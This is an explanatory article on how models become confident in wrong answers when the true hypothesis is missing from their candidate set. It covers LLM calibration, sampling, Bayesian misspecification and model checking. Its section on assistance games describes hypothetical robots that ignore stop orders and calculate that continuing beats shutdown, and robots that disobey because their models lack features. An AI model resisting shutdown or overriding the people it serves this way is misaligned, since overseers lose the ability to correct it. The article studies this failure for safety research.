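# The missing-option problem in models that weigh only the hypotheses they generate

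## What it means for the right option to be missing

Many AI systems answer a question by generating a few candidate answers, causes or plans and then choosing among them. The missing-option problem arises when the system doesn't generate the correct candidate. It still divides its confidence among the candidates it has, so it can end up nearly certain of something false. Statisticians, philosophers of science and machine-learning researchers have encountered the problem under different names, and it now occurs in the language models that people use for diagnosis and planning.

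Suppose an engineer asks such a model, running as an agent that can read logs and run commands, why a web service is failing. The agent lists three possible causes and gives each a probability: 70 percent that the machine has run out of memory, 20 percent that the network is dropping connections, and 10 percent that the latest release contains a bug. The actual cause is an expired certificate, the file a server uses to prove its identity to programs that connect to it. The three listed causes are the option set, and the expired certificate is the missing option. Because the three probabilities add up to 100 percent, they leave no probability for the expired certificate, and the list gives the engineer no reason to check the certificate's date.

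### Where the candidates and the numbers come from

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each position, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a sampling procedure draws one at random according to those probabilities, so the same question can get a different answer on a second run. An option set may come from many runs, or from one run in which the prompt asks for a list. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the question and the tokens before it. The answer "expired certificate" therefore has a probability even if the model never generates it.

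Three kinds of score are common. Answer frequency is the share of runs that give an answer, so if seven runs in ten name memory as the cause, memory scores 70 percent. Token probability uses the product just described, often with an adjustment for length. Stated confidence comes from asking the model for a number, or from asking whether an answer is true and taking the probability of the token "True". In *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) object that all these methods produce a single figure, which hides where the uncertainty comes from. A missing option raises a more basic problem, because each method scores only answers that somebody has proposed. A cause that no run produced has a frequency of zero, and nobody thinks to ask for its token probability.

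A model's stated confidences in competing answers need not add up to 100 percent. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, give the example of a model that knows nothing about Kang Ji-hwan and may put 60 percent on 1980 as Kang's birth year and, in a separate query, 60 percent on 1990. Their method has the model generate alternatives to its own answer, collects a confidence for each one separately, and divides by the total. They skip the division when the total is below 100 percent, because the set may then contain no claim that the model treats as true.

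That exception matters for the web service. If separate queries had given memory 35 percent, the network 10 and the release 5, dividing each by the total would turn them into 70, 20 and 10 and hide the unassigned half. But a low total is not a dependable warning. When Wang and Stengel-Eskin tested Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 1,000 trivia questions, the total confidence had a higher mean and median on the questions it got wrong than on those it got right.

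A model is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80 percent of the answers it gives with 80 percent confidence are right. Researchers usually check this by sorting answers into bands of confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bands. *CALIBER* (2026) notes that a model that always reports its own average accuracy looks calibrated by this measure, even though its confidence doesn't show which answers are wrong.

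Current models are often poorly calibrated. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least an even chance of resolving. Its mean forecast for the 87 conjectures that survived an audit was 0.617, but it resolved only 9 (0.103). The forecasts were still somewhat informative, since a randomly chosen success had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure about 71 percent of the time. In a question-answering test of models from six laboratories, *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) counted 167 wrong answers, of which 120 had a stated confidence above 80 out of 100. Neither result distinguishes answers the model never considered from answers it considered but did not choose.

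### Generation and selection

To separate them, one can split accuracy into two factors. Generation produces the option set and selection chooses from it. If an option set without the right answer always leads to a wrong answer, then

P(correct) = P(right option in set) × P(chosen, given that it is in the set).

Suppose the true cause is on the agent's list in 60 percent of incidents, and the agent picks it in 90 percent of those. Its accuracy is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, but it reports 0.9 because it considers only the causes on its list.

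The agent's 0.9 confidence is perfectly calibrated when the true cause is on its list. Out of 1,000 incidents, the list includes the true cause in 600, and the agent names it in 540 of those, or 90 percent. In the other 400, the agent also reports 0.9 but is always wrong. Its overall accuracy is therefore 54 percent, 36 points below its reported confidence. The agent would pass a multiple-choice test that always included the right answer, because such a test would have no cases like those 400.

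Someone could train the agent to report 0.54 instead. It would then be calibrated over all 1,000 incidents, but the certificate would still be missing from the list. The engineer would know to trust every diagnosis somewhat less, but not which ones were wrong or where else to look. Even if the agent always picked the right diagnosis when it was listed, it would be right only 60 percent of the time.

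Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, write the accuracy of repeated sampling as the same product. *Where Do Test-Time Scaling and Training Fall Short in Individual Stance Prediction?* (2026) measures both factors on the task of predicting a particular person's stance. With Google's Gemini Flash, a method that elicits varied candidates had the right stance in the set for 73.2 percent of targets and chose it in 34.8 percent of those. Choosing at random would have been right in about 25 percent of those cases, since there were about four distinct candidates per target. A method that selects by agreement had the right stance in the set for only 33.8 percent of targets and chose it in 81 percent of those. The products are about 25 and 27 percent, so the two methods are almost equally accurate, but the first fails mostly by choosing the wrong candidate and the second by not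 having the right one in the set. A developer could not tell from accuracy alone which step to repair.

### Four ways to lose the certificate

An engineer who reads only the agent's final list cannot tell why the certificate is missing from it. The certificate may never have come up in any run or line of reasoning. This is the clearest case of a missing option, and its causes are discussed below.

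The agent may also have raised the certificate early and dismissed it. Strictly, this is a failure of selection, but a final report often omits the causes the agent rejected, so a reader can't distinguish it from a missing option. *ARBOR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traced the reasoning of Qwen3-8B on logic puzzles, arithmetic games and planning tasks. Depending on the task, between a sixth and a third of the failing attempts contained a complete correct solution at some point. The model seldom went back to it, and it returned to lines of thought it had rejected far less often than to lines it had merely dropped. An earlier study, *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (2025), gives a much higher figure, over 70 percent of incorrect responses, but it counts any line of thought that a judging model considered sufficient to reach the answer. *ARBOR*'s stricter count is the better guide to how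 often a model discards a finished answer, though it comes from one small model.

The same loss occurs when a model is run several times. *ScaleDiag* (2026), which has models locate the right spot to click on a screen, found that 23.1 percent of its model-item pairs had both correct and incorrect samples. When extra samples included the right spot, it often appeared only once or twice in eight tries, so a rule that favours the densest cluster of clicks missed it.

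A third possibility is that the model had the certificate in some form but did not state it. Establishing this requires access to the model's private reasoning or internal activations. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) trained a simple classifier on the activations of three small open models to judge whether an answer was correct. On 9 percent of questions, the classifier ranked the true answer above every wrong candidate, although the model had not produced that answer once in 1,000 samples. The researchers had to supply the true answer before the classifier could rank it, so the finding shows that the model held enough information to recognise the answer but does not show that the answer had occurred to it.

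Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, found something similar in larger models. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 could reproduce 95 to 98 percent of 2,150 facts when they saw the text that originally led up to each fact. But without intermediate reasoning, they failed to recall 25 to 33 percent of the facts when asked ordinary questions.

Finally, the system may have no way to express the answer. A monitoring program that must output one of three codes, for memory, network and release, cannot report a certificate problem however strong the evidence. Statisticians call the general condition, in which no hypothesis under consideration is true, misspecification. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) points out that the resulting error remains even with infinite data and perfectly stable training. A language model that writes free text can describe almost any cause,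 so it probably faces this problem mainly when a developer imposes a fixed format or when the cause involves a concept that nobody has yet put into words.

### Bad luck and near-zero probability

In the earlier example, the certificate never came up. Let p be the probability that a single run names it. If the runs are independent, the probability that all N runs miss it is (1 − p)^N. An agent with a 1% chance of naming the certificate in each run therefore has about an 82% chance of never naming it in 20 runs.

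| Probability p of naming the cause in one run | Chance of missing it in 20 runs | In 300 runs | In 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.82 | 0.05 | practically 0 |
| 0.0001 | 0.998 | 0.97 | 0.37 |
| 0.000001 | 0.99998 | 0.9997 | 0.99 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the top row, the right option is missing by chance, and more sampling can fix that. With 299 runs, the chance of missing it falls below 5 percent. Reaching the same level takes about three million runs in the third row, and no number of runs is enough in the last row. After twenty runs without a certificate, the rows are almost impossible to tell apart. Statisticians can estimate the missing mass, which is the total probability of all answers that have not yet appeared, but a small missing mass does not guarantee that the right answer has already appeared.

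Both situations occur in practice. In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) analysed 256 attempts by a small Llama model at each of 500 competition mathematics problems. Single attempts were correct about 27 percent of the time, but 88 percent of the problems had at least one correct attempt, so for many problems the first miss was bad luck. But Gekhman and colleagues found that on 56 percent of their factual questions, all 1,000 samples were wrong. More samples would have added little, since on questions asking who wrote a book, the last 200 samples from one of the models contributed only 0.003 of probability.

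Extra samples can even do harm. In the mathematics data, the most frequent answer was right on only 45 percent of problems, a level that voting reached after about 64 attempts. Bay and Yearick prove that when the most frequent answer is wrong, more sampling only makes it more likely to win. In the web service example, if seven of ten runs blame memory, that 70 percent has a standard error of about 14 points. If 700 of 1,000 runs do, the error falls to 1.4 points, which makes the estimate of how often the agent blames memory ten times more precise but still leaves the certificate out of the agent's hypotheses.

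The formula holds for one question with a fixed p, and applying it to an average p over different questions makes sampling look better than it is. Zhao and Ren give the extreme case, in which half the questions have p = 0 and half have p = 1. Two draws cover half of the questions, but the formula applied to the average p of 0.5 predicts three quarters. A list of twenty causes written in one run is also not equivalent to twenty independent draws, since each item depends on those before it.

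When p is close to zero, the useful step is to raise it. A different prompt, new evidence, or a suggestion from a person or another model might do this. Calderon and colleagues report that letting models reason before answering recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts that the models had stored but could not recall directly. Drawing more answers in the same way might not have recovered those facts, though reasoning can only help with what the model already has in some form.

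### Why noise and ignorance do not cover it

Researchers commonly divide uncertainty into aleatoric uncertainty, or noise, which is randomness in the thing predicted, and epistemic uncertainty, or ignorance, which better data or a better model could reduce. A missing option seems to count as ignorance, and by one definition it does. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) measures ignorance as the divergence between the true distribution of answers and the model's. When only one answer is right, this reduces to −log q, where q is the probability the model gives that answer. The agent's q for the certificate is near zero, so its ignorance by this measure is very large.

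But computing that number requires knowing the answer. In practice, people estimate ignorance from the spread of the model's answers or from disagreement among several models. Probabilities of 70, 20 and 10 percent have an entropy of 1.16 bits whether the culprit is memory or the certificate. Tomov and colleagues prove that, for questions with a single right answer, high spread guarantees considerable ignorance. Low spread makes low ignorance only probable, and even that depends on the model being accurate on average, because a confident wrong answer can have the same low spread as a confident right one.

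An omitted cause can even be mistaken for noise. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, show that widely used estimates of ignorance leave out systematic error, including the error that arises when the truth lies outside the model's hypothesis space. They also show that this error inflates the estimate of noise. A monitoring program with no code for certificates might therefore treat a predictable certificate failure as random. According to *Position* (2025), a separate paper about language-model agents, some researchers count as noise any error that the chosen class of models cannot remove, while others count it as ignorance because a richer class could remove it.

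More data of the same kind may not help either. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, constructs a case in which a hidden bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, determines the outcome at one location, but all the training data come from another, where outcomes are coin flips unrelated to the bit. No amount of that data reduces the uncertainty about the bit, but one observation at the right location removes it. Similarly, the agent could read thousands of memory graphs and learn nothing about the certificate, while checking the expiry date once would show whether it had expired. The agent is worse off than the learner in Young's case because its option set doesn't include the certificate. In Young's case both values of the bit are under consideration from the start, so a calculation can show that the unvisited location is worth a visit. A calculation over the agent's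 three listed causes gives the expiry date no value as evidence.

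## How evidence can make a model certain of a wrong hypothesis

Evidence that points to an unlisted cause can raise the probability of a listed one. Suppose the agent diagnosing the web service finds a log line that reports a failed handshake, the exchange in which two computers set up a secure connection. It might appear in 90 percent of incidents with an expired certificate, which is not on the agent's list, but in only 2 percent of those with a network fault and 0.1 percent of those due to memory or the new release. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities given evidence, multiplies each listed cause's prior (its probability before the evidence) by the probability of the evidence under that cause. This gives 0.7 × 0.001 for memory, 0.2 × 0.02 for the network and 0.1 × 0.001 for the release, which add up to 0.0048. Dividing each product by that total gives the new probabilities,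 called the posterior, which add up to one. The probability of a network fault rises from 20 percent to 83 percent.

The line was unlikely under every cause on the agent's list, which together predict it in only about one incident in 200. That total, 0.0048, is the only figure in the calculation that suggests a cause is missing, and dividing by it removes it from the result. The certificate has a prior of zero, so its probability stays at zero whatever the evidence. Language models seldom work through this formula explicitly, but an agent that applied it perfectly would still blame the network.

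### The closest wrong hypothesis wins

When the true hypothesis is missing, more evidence can make a model more certain of a wrong one. Suppose a coin's true heads rate is 0.8, but a model considers only 0.4 and 0.5, with equal priors. Each head multiplies the odds for 0.5 over 0.4 by 0.5/0.4, or 1.25. Each tail multiplies them by 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83. After 80 heads and 20 tails, the odds are 1.25^80 × 0.833^20, or about 1.5 million to one in favor of 0.5, even though the true rate is 0.8.

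| Tosses (80 percent heads) | Odds for 0.5 over 0.4 | Posterior for 0.5 | Chance that a fair coin gives at least this many heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 to 1 | 0.81 | 0.05 |
| 20 | 17 to 1 | 0.94 | 0.006 |
| 50 | 1,200 to 1 | 0.999 | 0.00001 |
| 100 | 1.5 million to 1 | 0.9999993 | 0.0000000006 |

By the last row, the model is almost certain that the coin is fair, although a fair coin would produce 80 or more heads only about 6 times in 10 billion. The odds only compare the two hypotheses with each other, so the last column is needed to show how well the better one fits the tosses.

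The Kullback-Leibler divergence explains how fast the odds grow. It measures how far a hypothesis is from the truth, as the average amount per observation by which the logarithm of the true probability exceeds the logarithm of the hypothesis's probability. For a coin with true rate p and hypothesised rate q, it is

D(p‖q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)),

and it is zero only when q equals p. Here D(0.8‖0.5) is about 0.193 and D(0.8‖0.4) is about 0.335. The logarithm of the odds grows on average by the difference, 0.142 per toss, so 100 tosses give 14.2, and e^14.2 is about 1.5 million. The odds depend only on that difference. Two hypotheses that were both much further from the truth, but separated by the same 0.142, would produce the same confidence.

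Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved the general result that, under certain conditions, the posterior becomes confined to the hypotheses closest to the truth as data accumulate, whether or not any of them is true. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, extended this to models that a finite number of parameters can't describe, again measuring closeness by Kullback-Leibler divergence. The closest hypothesis needs some prior probability, but very little. If the coin model had assigned a prior of one in a million to a heads rate of 0.8, the same 100 tosses would have raised the probability of that rate above 99 percent.

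Berk also showed that several hypotheses can tie for closest to the truth, in which case the posterior need not settle. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) gives a simple example with two hypotheses about a coin's probability of heads, 0.2 and 0.8. If the coin is fair, both are equally wrong. Each head multiplies the odds for 0.8 by four and each tail divides them by four, so 55 heads and 45 tails give odds of 4^10, about a million to one. A fair coin lands at least that far from an even split, in either direction, in about 37 percent of runs of 100 tosses. As tossing continues, the favored hypothesis changes repeatedly, and much of the time the model is nearly certain of whichever one is ahead.

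Researchers have seen this behaviour in real data. *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* (2020) documents prominent applications in macroeconomics and neuroscience in which almost all the probability went to one model, even when other measures of fit showed no large differences between the candidates. Genetic datasets used to study evolutionary trees are very large, and *Introduction. Statistical and computational challenges in molecular phylogenetics and evolution* describes analyses that can become increasingly certain of an incorrect tree as data accumulate, when the competing trees are almost equally right or equally wrong.

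### Closed and open lists

In 1994 the statisticians José Bernardo and Adrian Smith distinguished three relations between a list of models and the truth. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017) define them in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*. In an M-closed problem, the true model is on the list, but nobody knows which one it is. In an M-complete problem, the researcher believes a fuller model but uses the simpler ones on the list because they are easier to compute or explain. In an M-open problem, she knows that the true model is not on the list but cannot write it down, perhaps for lack of time or expertise.

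Bayes' rule gives sensible probabilities in the M-closed case. *Limitations of "Limitations of Bayesian leave-one-out cross-validation for model selection"* (2018) argues that real problems are almost always M-open. *A Cheat Sheet for Bayesian Prediction* (2023) warns that treating an M-complete problem as M-closed often produces a biased prediction from a wrong model. The agent with three causes is worse off than the M-open researcher, who at least knows that her list is incomplete.

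Yao and colleagues recommend stacking for M-open problems. Stacking finds the weighted blend of models that best predicts each data point from the others, rather than trying to identify the true model. Applied to the fair coin with hypotheses 0.2 and 0.8, it gives each roughly half the weight and so predicts heads about half the time, which is correct even though both hypotheses are false. It can't predict correctly for the coin that lands heads 80 percent of the time, because no blend of 0.4 and 0.5 exceeds 0.5. Similarly, an engineer who blended the memory, network and release hypotheses still wouldn't learn that the certificate needs renewing.

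### Checking the fit

A researcher can find out that a hypothesis fits badly without having a better one in mind. The usual tool is the posterior predictive check, which Irwin Guttman proposed in 1967 and Donald Rubin in 1984. *Holdout Predictive Checks for Bayesian Model Criticism* (Moran, Blei and Ranganath, 2019) describes the procedure. The researcher computes the posterior from the observed data, then repeatedly draws a hypothesis from the posterior and uses it to simulate a dataset of the same size. She chooses a statistic, such as the number of heads, and calculates it for the real data and for each simulated dataset. The p-value is the share of simulated datasets whose statistic is at least as large as the real one. In the coin example, nearly every draw selects the fair coin, so the simulated counts cluster around 50 and a count of 80 practically never appears.

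*Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (2010) argues that such checks should be central to the work, and that treating posterior probabilities as the end product has encouraged researchers to compare models without checking any of them. A failed check does not supply the missing hypothesis, but it does show where the model falls short, and some AI systems use the variation a model leaves unexplained to guide the search for new hypotheses.

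Calibration tests on simulated data cannot show whether a model describes the real data, because the simulations assume that the model is true. *Posterior simulation-based calibration tests of phylogenetic dating methods* examined a model of the evolutionary tree of horseflies. Its parameter estimates were well calibrated in tests on simulated data, but the trees inferred from the real data differed slightly from those the model predicted, both in the relative lengths of inner and outer branches and in a measure of when branching occurred. These differences were enough to show that the tree model was wrong.

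### When a wrong hypothesis passes

Each check tests only one feature of the data. A machine that alternates between heads and tails gives 50 heads in 100 tosses, so the fair-coin hypothesis passes a check on the number of heads. It fails badly on the number of switches, since a fair coin switches about 50 times in 100 tosses and this machine switches 99 times. *Bayesian Workflow* (2020) says there is no general rule for choosing checks. It advises looking for ones that are likely to fail if the model would give misleading answers to the questions that matter most.

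The ordinary check also uses the same data twice, to fit the model and to test it, which can hide a serious misfit. Moran and colleagues fit a bell-shaped Gaussian distribution to data from a Cauchy distribution, whose extreme values are so common that sample averages never converge, and use the mean as the test statistic. As the sample grows, the p-value approaches 0.5, exactly as it would if the data were Gaussian. Fitting moves the model's mean to the data's mean, so the two agree in both cases. *Visualization in Bayesian workflow* (2017) gives the same warning about statistics that match a fitted parameter, and *Calibrated Model Criticism Using Split Predictive Checks* (2022) notes that using the data twice generally pulls p-values away from the extremes, which hides misspecification.

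As a remedy, Moran and colleagues propose fitting the model on one part of the data and comparing its simulations with the other part. As the amount of data grows, the probability that this check rejects the Gaussian model of Cauchy data approaches one. In a regression with 50 observations and 100 coefficients, it also rejected models that had fitted noise, while the ordinary check accepted them. However, splitting the data makes each part smaller, so the check may miss a modest misfit. In the Cauchy case, a different statistic, such as the largest value, would have revealed the error without a split.

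A flexible hypothesis is harder to show wrong. If the agent's network hypothesis is only that connections sometimes fail, it is compatible with nearly any pattern of failed requests, including the pattern from an expired certificate. In *Identifiability and Falsifiability*, Cademartori (2023) studies what happens when researchers respond to a poor fit by adding parameters. He derives bounds on how precisely the data pin down the parameters and on how readily the data reveal a bad fit. Both bounds tend to worsen as the model grows, and extensions that protect one are more likely to harm the other. The bounds may be loose, and he shows that looking at the parameters jointly can recover some of the lost power. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that making the listed hypotheses more flexible can make up for a missing one.

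Checking a model against existing data can't reveal a missing hypothesis that predicts the same data as a listed one. For example, a fair coin and a fair coin that a magician will swap after the hundredth toss have the same probabilities for the first hundred tosses, so holding back half of those tosses as a test can't distinguish them.

### Being sure of the wrong objective

The same problem arises when the hypotheses are about what a person wants. In inverse reinforcement learning, a robot infers a person's objective from her behaviour. The designer usually writes the objective as a weighted sum of features, such as a cup's distance from the table and its distance from a laptop, and the robot infers the weights. If the person mainly wants the cup kept away from her body, and the sum doesn't include that distance, no choice of weights is right. The robot can still become confident in the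 weights that come closest to explaining her movements.

This matters for a proposal to make robots safe by keeping them uncertain about their reward. In an assistance game, also called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a person and a robot share a reward that only the person knows. An order to stop is evidence that the robot's plan is bad, so an uncertain robot expects to do better by obeying. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objects that this reasoning depends on the robot having a correct model.

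In his example, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The risky action is worth either 2 or −50, and only the person knows which. In 10 percent of cases, a programming error makes the robot calculate 2 + 52θ instead, so it always takes the risky action, whatever the person orders. In 5 percent of cases, the error occurs and θ = 1, so the person loses 50, an average loss of 2.5 over all cases. The other cases add at most 1.45 to that average, so the person would do better without the robot. Adding a shutdown option doesn't help, because the faulty robot calculates that continuing is worth more than stopping under either value of θ.

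Carey's worked cases use a sign error, but he says that a wrong prior would cause the same trouble. Suppose the formula is correct but the robot gives θ = 1 a prior of zero. It then values the risky action at exactly 2. Carey's robots allow for a chance below 1 percent that the person gives a random order, so this robot treats every order to stop as random. Repeating the order has no effect, because the probability of θ = 1 stays at zero.

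The objection limits the theorem about assistance games but does not refute it. *Human Control* (2023) proves that an agent in such a game respects shutdown requests under certain conditions, including that the agent knows what the person has observed and that the person never asks for shutdown needlessly. Carey argues that a shutdown button is there for when the designers got something wrong. In his example, hard-coding the robot to obey the button makes the average reward positive again, but only if the robot cannot avoid the situations in which the button works. He therefore favors a small, separately verified shutdown module that the robot has no incentive to remove.

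Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, simulated what happens when a robot's model lacks features that the person cares about. The robot disobeyed more than it should have, and sometimes the person would have been better off with one that simply followed orders. Unnecessary features instead made the robot more obedient, and it still learned the right objective in the end. A small example shows why missing features lead to disobedience. If three actions score (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1) on the two features the robot knows, no weighting makes the middle action better than both of the others, so a robot that maximises a weighted sum will not choose it, however often the person orders it.

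The same paper bases a test on this. If a robot's features are complete, one common method of estimating the weights should lead it to agree with nearly every person's first order. The robot therefore obeys for a trial period, ten orders in the simulations, and counts how often its own estimate would have led to the ordered action. If the count is too low, it continues to obey. The test recovered much of the loss from missing features, but Carey describes a robot that would pass such a test and still choose badly. If its model has a single label for two different actions, the robot can predict the person's choices perfectly and then carry out the worse action every time.

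### When every listed objective makes the person look irrational

In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) have the robot check how well its listed objectives explain a person's movement while it infers her objective. They assume that the probability of a movement u, given objective θ, is proportional to exp(−β C_θ(u)), where C_θ(u) is the movement's cost under that objective and β describes how closely the person sticks to it. At β = 0 she moves at random, and as β grows her movements become closer to perfect. Earlier methods fix β in advance, but here the robot infers it together with θ. If β comes out low for every θ, the person's movement looks almost random under every listed objective. The robot can then stop and ask, or learn little from the movement. At β = 0 it learns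 nothing, because the movement is equally probable under every objective.

In a test of this, twelve people guided a robot arm holding a cup of coffee from a cupboard shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot's model included three features: efficiency of motion, distance from the table and distance from the laptop. When the researchers asked people to avoid the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations produced high confidence in the right objective. When they asked people to keep the cup away from their own bodies, a feature missing from the model, the confidence measure β was low for every objective, and pooling all twelve demonstrations lowered it further.

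The method failed when the researchers changed the starting position. Some people who were avoiding their own bodies now also happened to stay away from the laptop, and the robot became confident that the laptop was what mattered. This is the same problem as before, because the missing hypothesis, that people were avoiding their own bodies, predicts the same data as the laptop hypothesis. Including demonstrations from people who passed close to the laptop lowered the robot's confidence, though the robot still slightly favored the laptop objective.

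In a further study, twelve participants physically corrected the arm while it moved. When the correction concerned a feature outside the robot's model, inferring β significantly reduced the gap between the robot's actual and intended behaviour, compared with treating every correction as meaningful. When the feature was in the model, the two methods did equally well. Participants reported less unwanted learning with the new method, but they didn't rate the robot as significantly better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted. This fits the method's design, which keeps the robot from learning something false but gives it no way to represent what the person was trying to teach it.

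A low β may also come from a clumsy person when the list of objectives is good. In one experiment, people were asked to keep the cup close to the table. Most lowered it gradually, while the robot's formula favoured dropping it to table height at once, so single demonstrations looked noisy even though the right objective was on the list. Pooling all twelve demonstrations identified that objective, whereas pooling made the objectives look worse in the case of the missing body feature. More demonstrations can therefore separate random clumsiness from a gap in the list. They help much less when people have a consistent habit that the formula for β gets wrong, and Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't tell a faulty list of objectives from a faulty model of human behaviour. They also expect gaps to be harder to detect as the list becomes richer, because some objective will then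 explain almost any single movement. Since a low β can have several causes, asking the person is a safer response than ignoring her.

Later work has made the robot's questions more precise. The robot in *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) compares several demonstrations and looks for features that vary widely among them, assuming that people keep a feature steady when they deliberately control it. It then describes in words which features it is unsure about and asks for demonstrations that address them. This recovered the intended objective better than random requests did. But a robot can measure variation only in features it already represents, so the method addresses neglected features more directly than missing ones.

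Other researchers let the list of goals grow. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) presents GOOD, a system in which a language model proposes new goals after each round of conversation, removes those that no longer seem likely, and ranks the rest by comparing them in pairs. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) adds evidence from what the person does, and its method significantly outperformed GOOD when the goals were open-ended. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) extends the approach to robots that a person and a machine control jointly. Its system infers goals such as opening the oven and follows them as they change, whereas many earlier shared-control systems could recognise only fixed locations or behaviours they had seen before. In all three, the person's goal gets no probability until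 the language model proposes it.

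## Leaving probability for hypotheses nobody has stated

One way to give unlisted hypotheses some probability is to add a catch-all, the hypothesis that the truth is something not listed, like "none of the above" on a test. The philosopher Abner Shimony proposed this in 1970 as a way for scientists who reason by Bayes' rule to keep an open mind. The agent diagnosing the web service could reserve 10 percent for the catch-all and scale its named causes down to 63 percent for memory, 18 for the network and 9 for the release. Its list would then cover every possibility. But the agent has no obvious way to determine how probable the catch-all is, or how likely each piece of evidence would be if the catch-all were true.

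### Two missing numbers

Shimony declined to give the catch-all a numerical prior. Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, agree with him, because scientists usually set a prior by comparing a theory with its rivals, and the catch-all has no content to compare. The statistician Leonard Savage, however, said in a debate with George Barnard, reprinted in *The “catch-all” factor* (Barnard, 2015), that a "something else" hypothesis is workable if one can believe in good faith that it is improbable. Good faith is a weak safeguard, because an agent that has overlooked the true cause may sincerely think its list is nearly complete.

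The second number is harder to find. For the log line about the failed handshake, the agent has a probability under each named cause: 0.02 for the network and 0.001 for the other two. The catch-all covers an expired certificate, a wrong system clock, a deliberate attack and whatever else could break the service. Its probability for the log line is an average over all of these, weighted by how likely each one is, and nobody can compute that average without listing them. Call it x. After the agent sees the line, the probability of a network fault is

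0.18 × 0.02 / (0.00432 + 0.1x),

where 0.00432 is the combined contribution of the three named causes.

| x, the chance of the log line if the cause is unlisted | Probability of a network fault | Probability of the catch-all |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83% | 0% |
| 0.01 | 68% | 19% |
| 0.1 | 25% | 70% |
| 1 | 3% | 96% |

Given the same log line, the network can be the most likely cause or an unlikely one, depending on x, the probability of the line if the cause is unlisted. The agent would have to make up a value for x, but it may still be able to work out whether the catch-all should gain or lose probability. The catch-all gains probability whenever x is above 0.0048, the probability of the line under the named causes together. An engineer who thinks unlisted faults often break handshakes has reason to believe x is higher than that, and so to keep looking for other causes.

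### When somebody names the certificate

Suppose a colleague now suggests an expired certificate. In *Bayes or Bust?* (1992), the philosopher John Earman described the catch-all as a reserve of probability. New theories are "shaven off" from it, and the odds among the old ones stay as they were. If the agent decides that the certificate deserved 2 of the catch-all's 10 points, the update looks like this:

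| Hypothesis | Prior | Probability of the log line | Product | Share among named causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 0.63 | 0.001 | 0.00063 | 3% |
| Network | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.0036 | 16% |
| Release | 0.09 | 0.001 | 0.00009 | 0.4% |
| Expired certificate | 0.02 | 0.9 | 0.018 | 81% |
| Remaining catch-all | 0.08 | unknown | unknown | |

The certificate explanation is now five times as probable as the network fault, although its prior was only a ninth as large. That ratio doesn't depend on how often the causes still in the catch-all produce the log line, but the explanation's overall probability does. It is 81 percent if those causes never produce the line and 18 percent if they always do.

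The agent had already seen the log line when the colleague spoke, so it had to ask what prior the certificate would have deserved before the line appeared. It is hard to explain how evidence that is already known can support a new theory, a difficulty philosophers call the problem of old evidence, after a 1980 argument by Clark Glymour. Wenmackers and Romeijn illustrate it with a food inspector who tests five dishes for Salmonella and gets five positive results. She assumes that a dish has a 1 percent chance of infection in a careful kitchen and a 20 percent chance in a careless one, so the results favor carelessness by 20^5, or 3.2 million, to one. But even a careless kitchen would produce five positives only about 3 times in 10,000, so she wonders whether the test strips are contaminated. If she gives all three hypotheses equal priors, the results make contaminated strips 3,125 times as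 probable as a careless kitchen.

Earman doubted that new theories could keep shaving probability off the reserve for long. If each took half of what remained in a 10 percent reserve, the tenth would start with about 0.01 percent. Wenmackers and Romeijn avoid this by treating the reserve's prior as an unknown number between zero and one and calculating only the ratios among named hypotheses. They accept that the resulting probabilities are conditional on the truth being on the current list. An engineer deciding whether to replace a network card or keep looking needs to know how likely it is that the true cause is on her list, and she can't work that out from the ratios.

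### Which of the old probabilities should give way

In the update above, the priors for memory, network and release kept their ratio of 7 to 2 to 1 when the certificate joined the list. The economists Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Probabilistic Sophistication and Reverse Bayesianism*, call this rule reverse Bayesianism. If A and B are two options that a person already had in mind, P is her probability before she becomes aware of a new one and P⁺ her probability afterwards, the rule requires

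P(A) / P(B) = P⁺(A) / P⁺(B).

The rule seems reasonable when the new option has no bearing on the old ones. Learning that tonight's film might be a drama shouldn't change anyone's view of whether it is more likely to be in French or German. But Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, give cases where the new option does matter. A man sees his partner enter his best friend's house on an evening when she had said she would be working late, and he concludes that the two are having an affair. Another friend points out that they may be planning his birthday party. This makes an affair less probable relative to ordinary friendship, although he had considered both explanations from the start.

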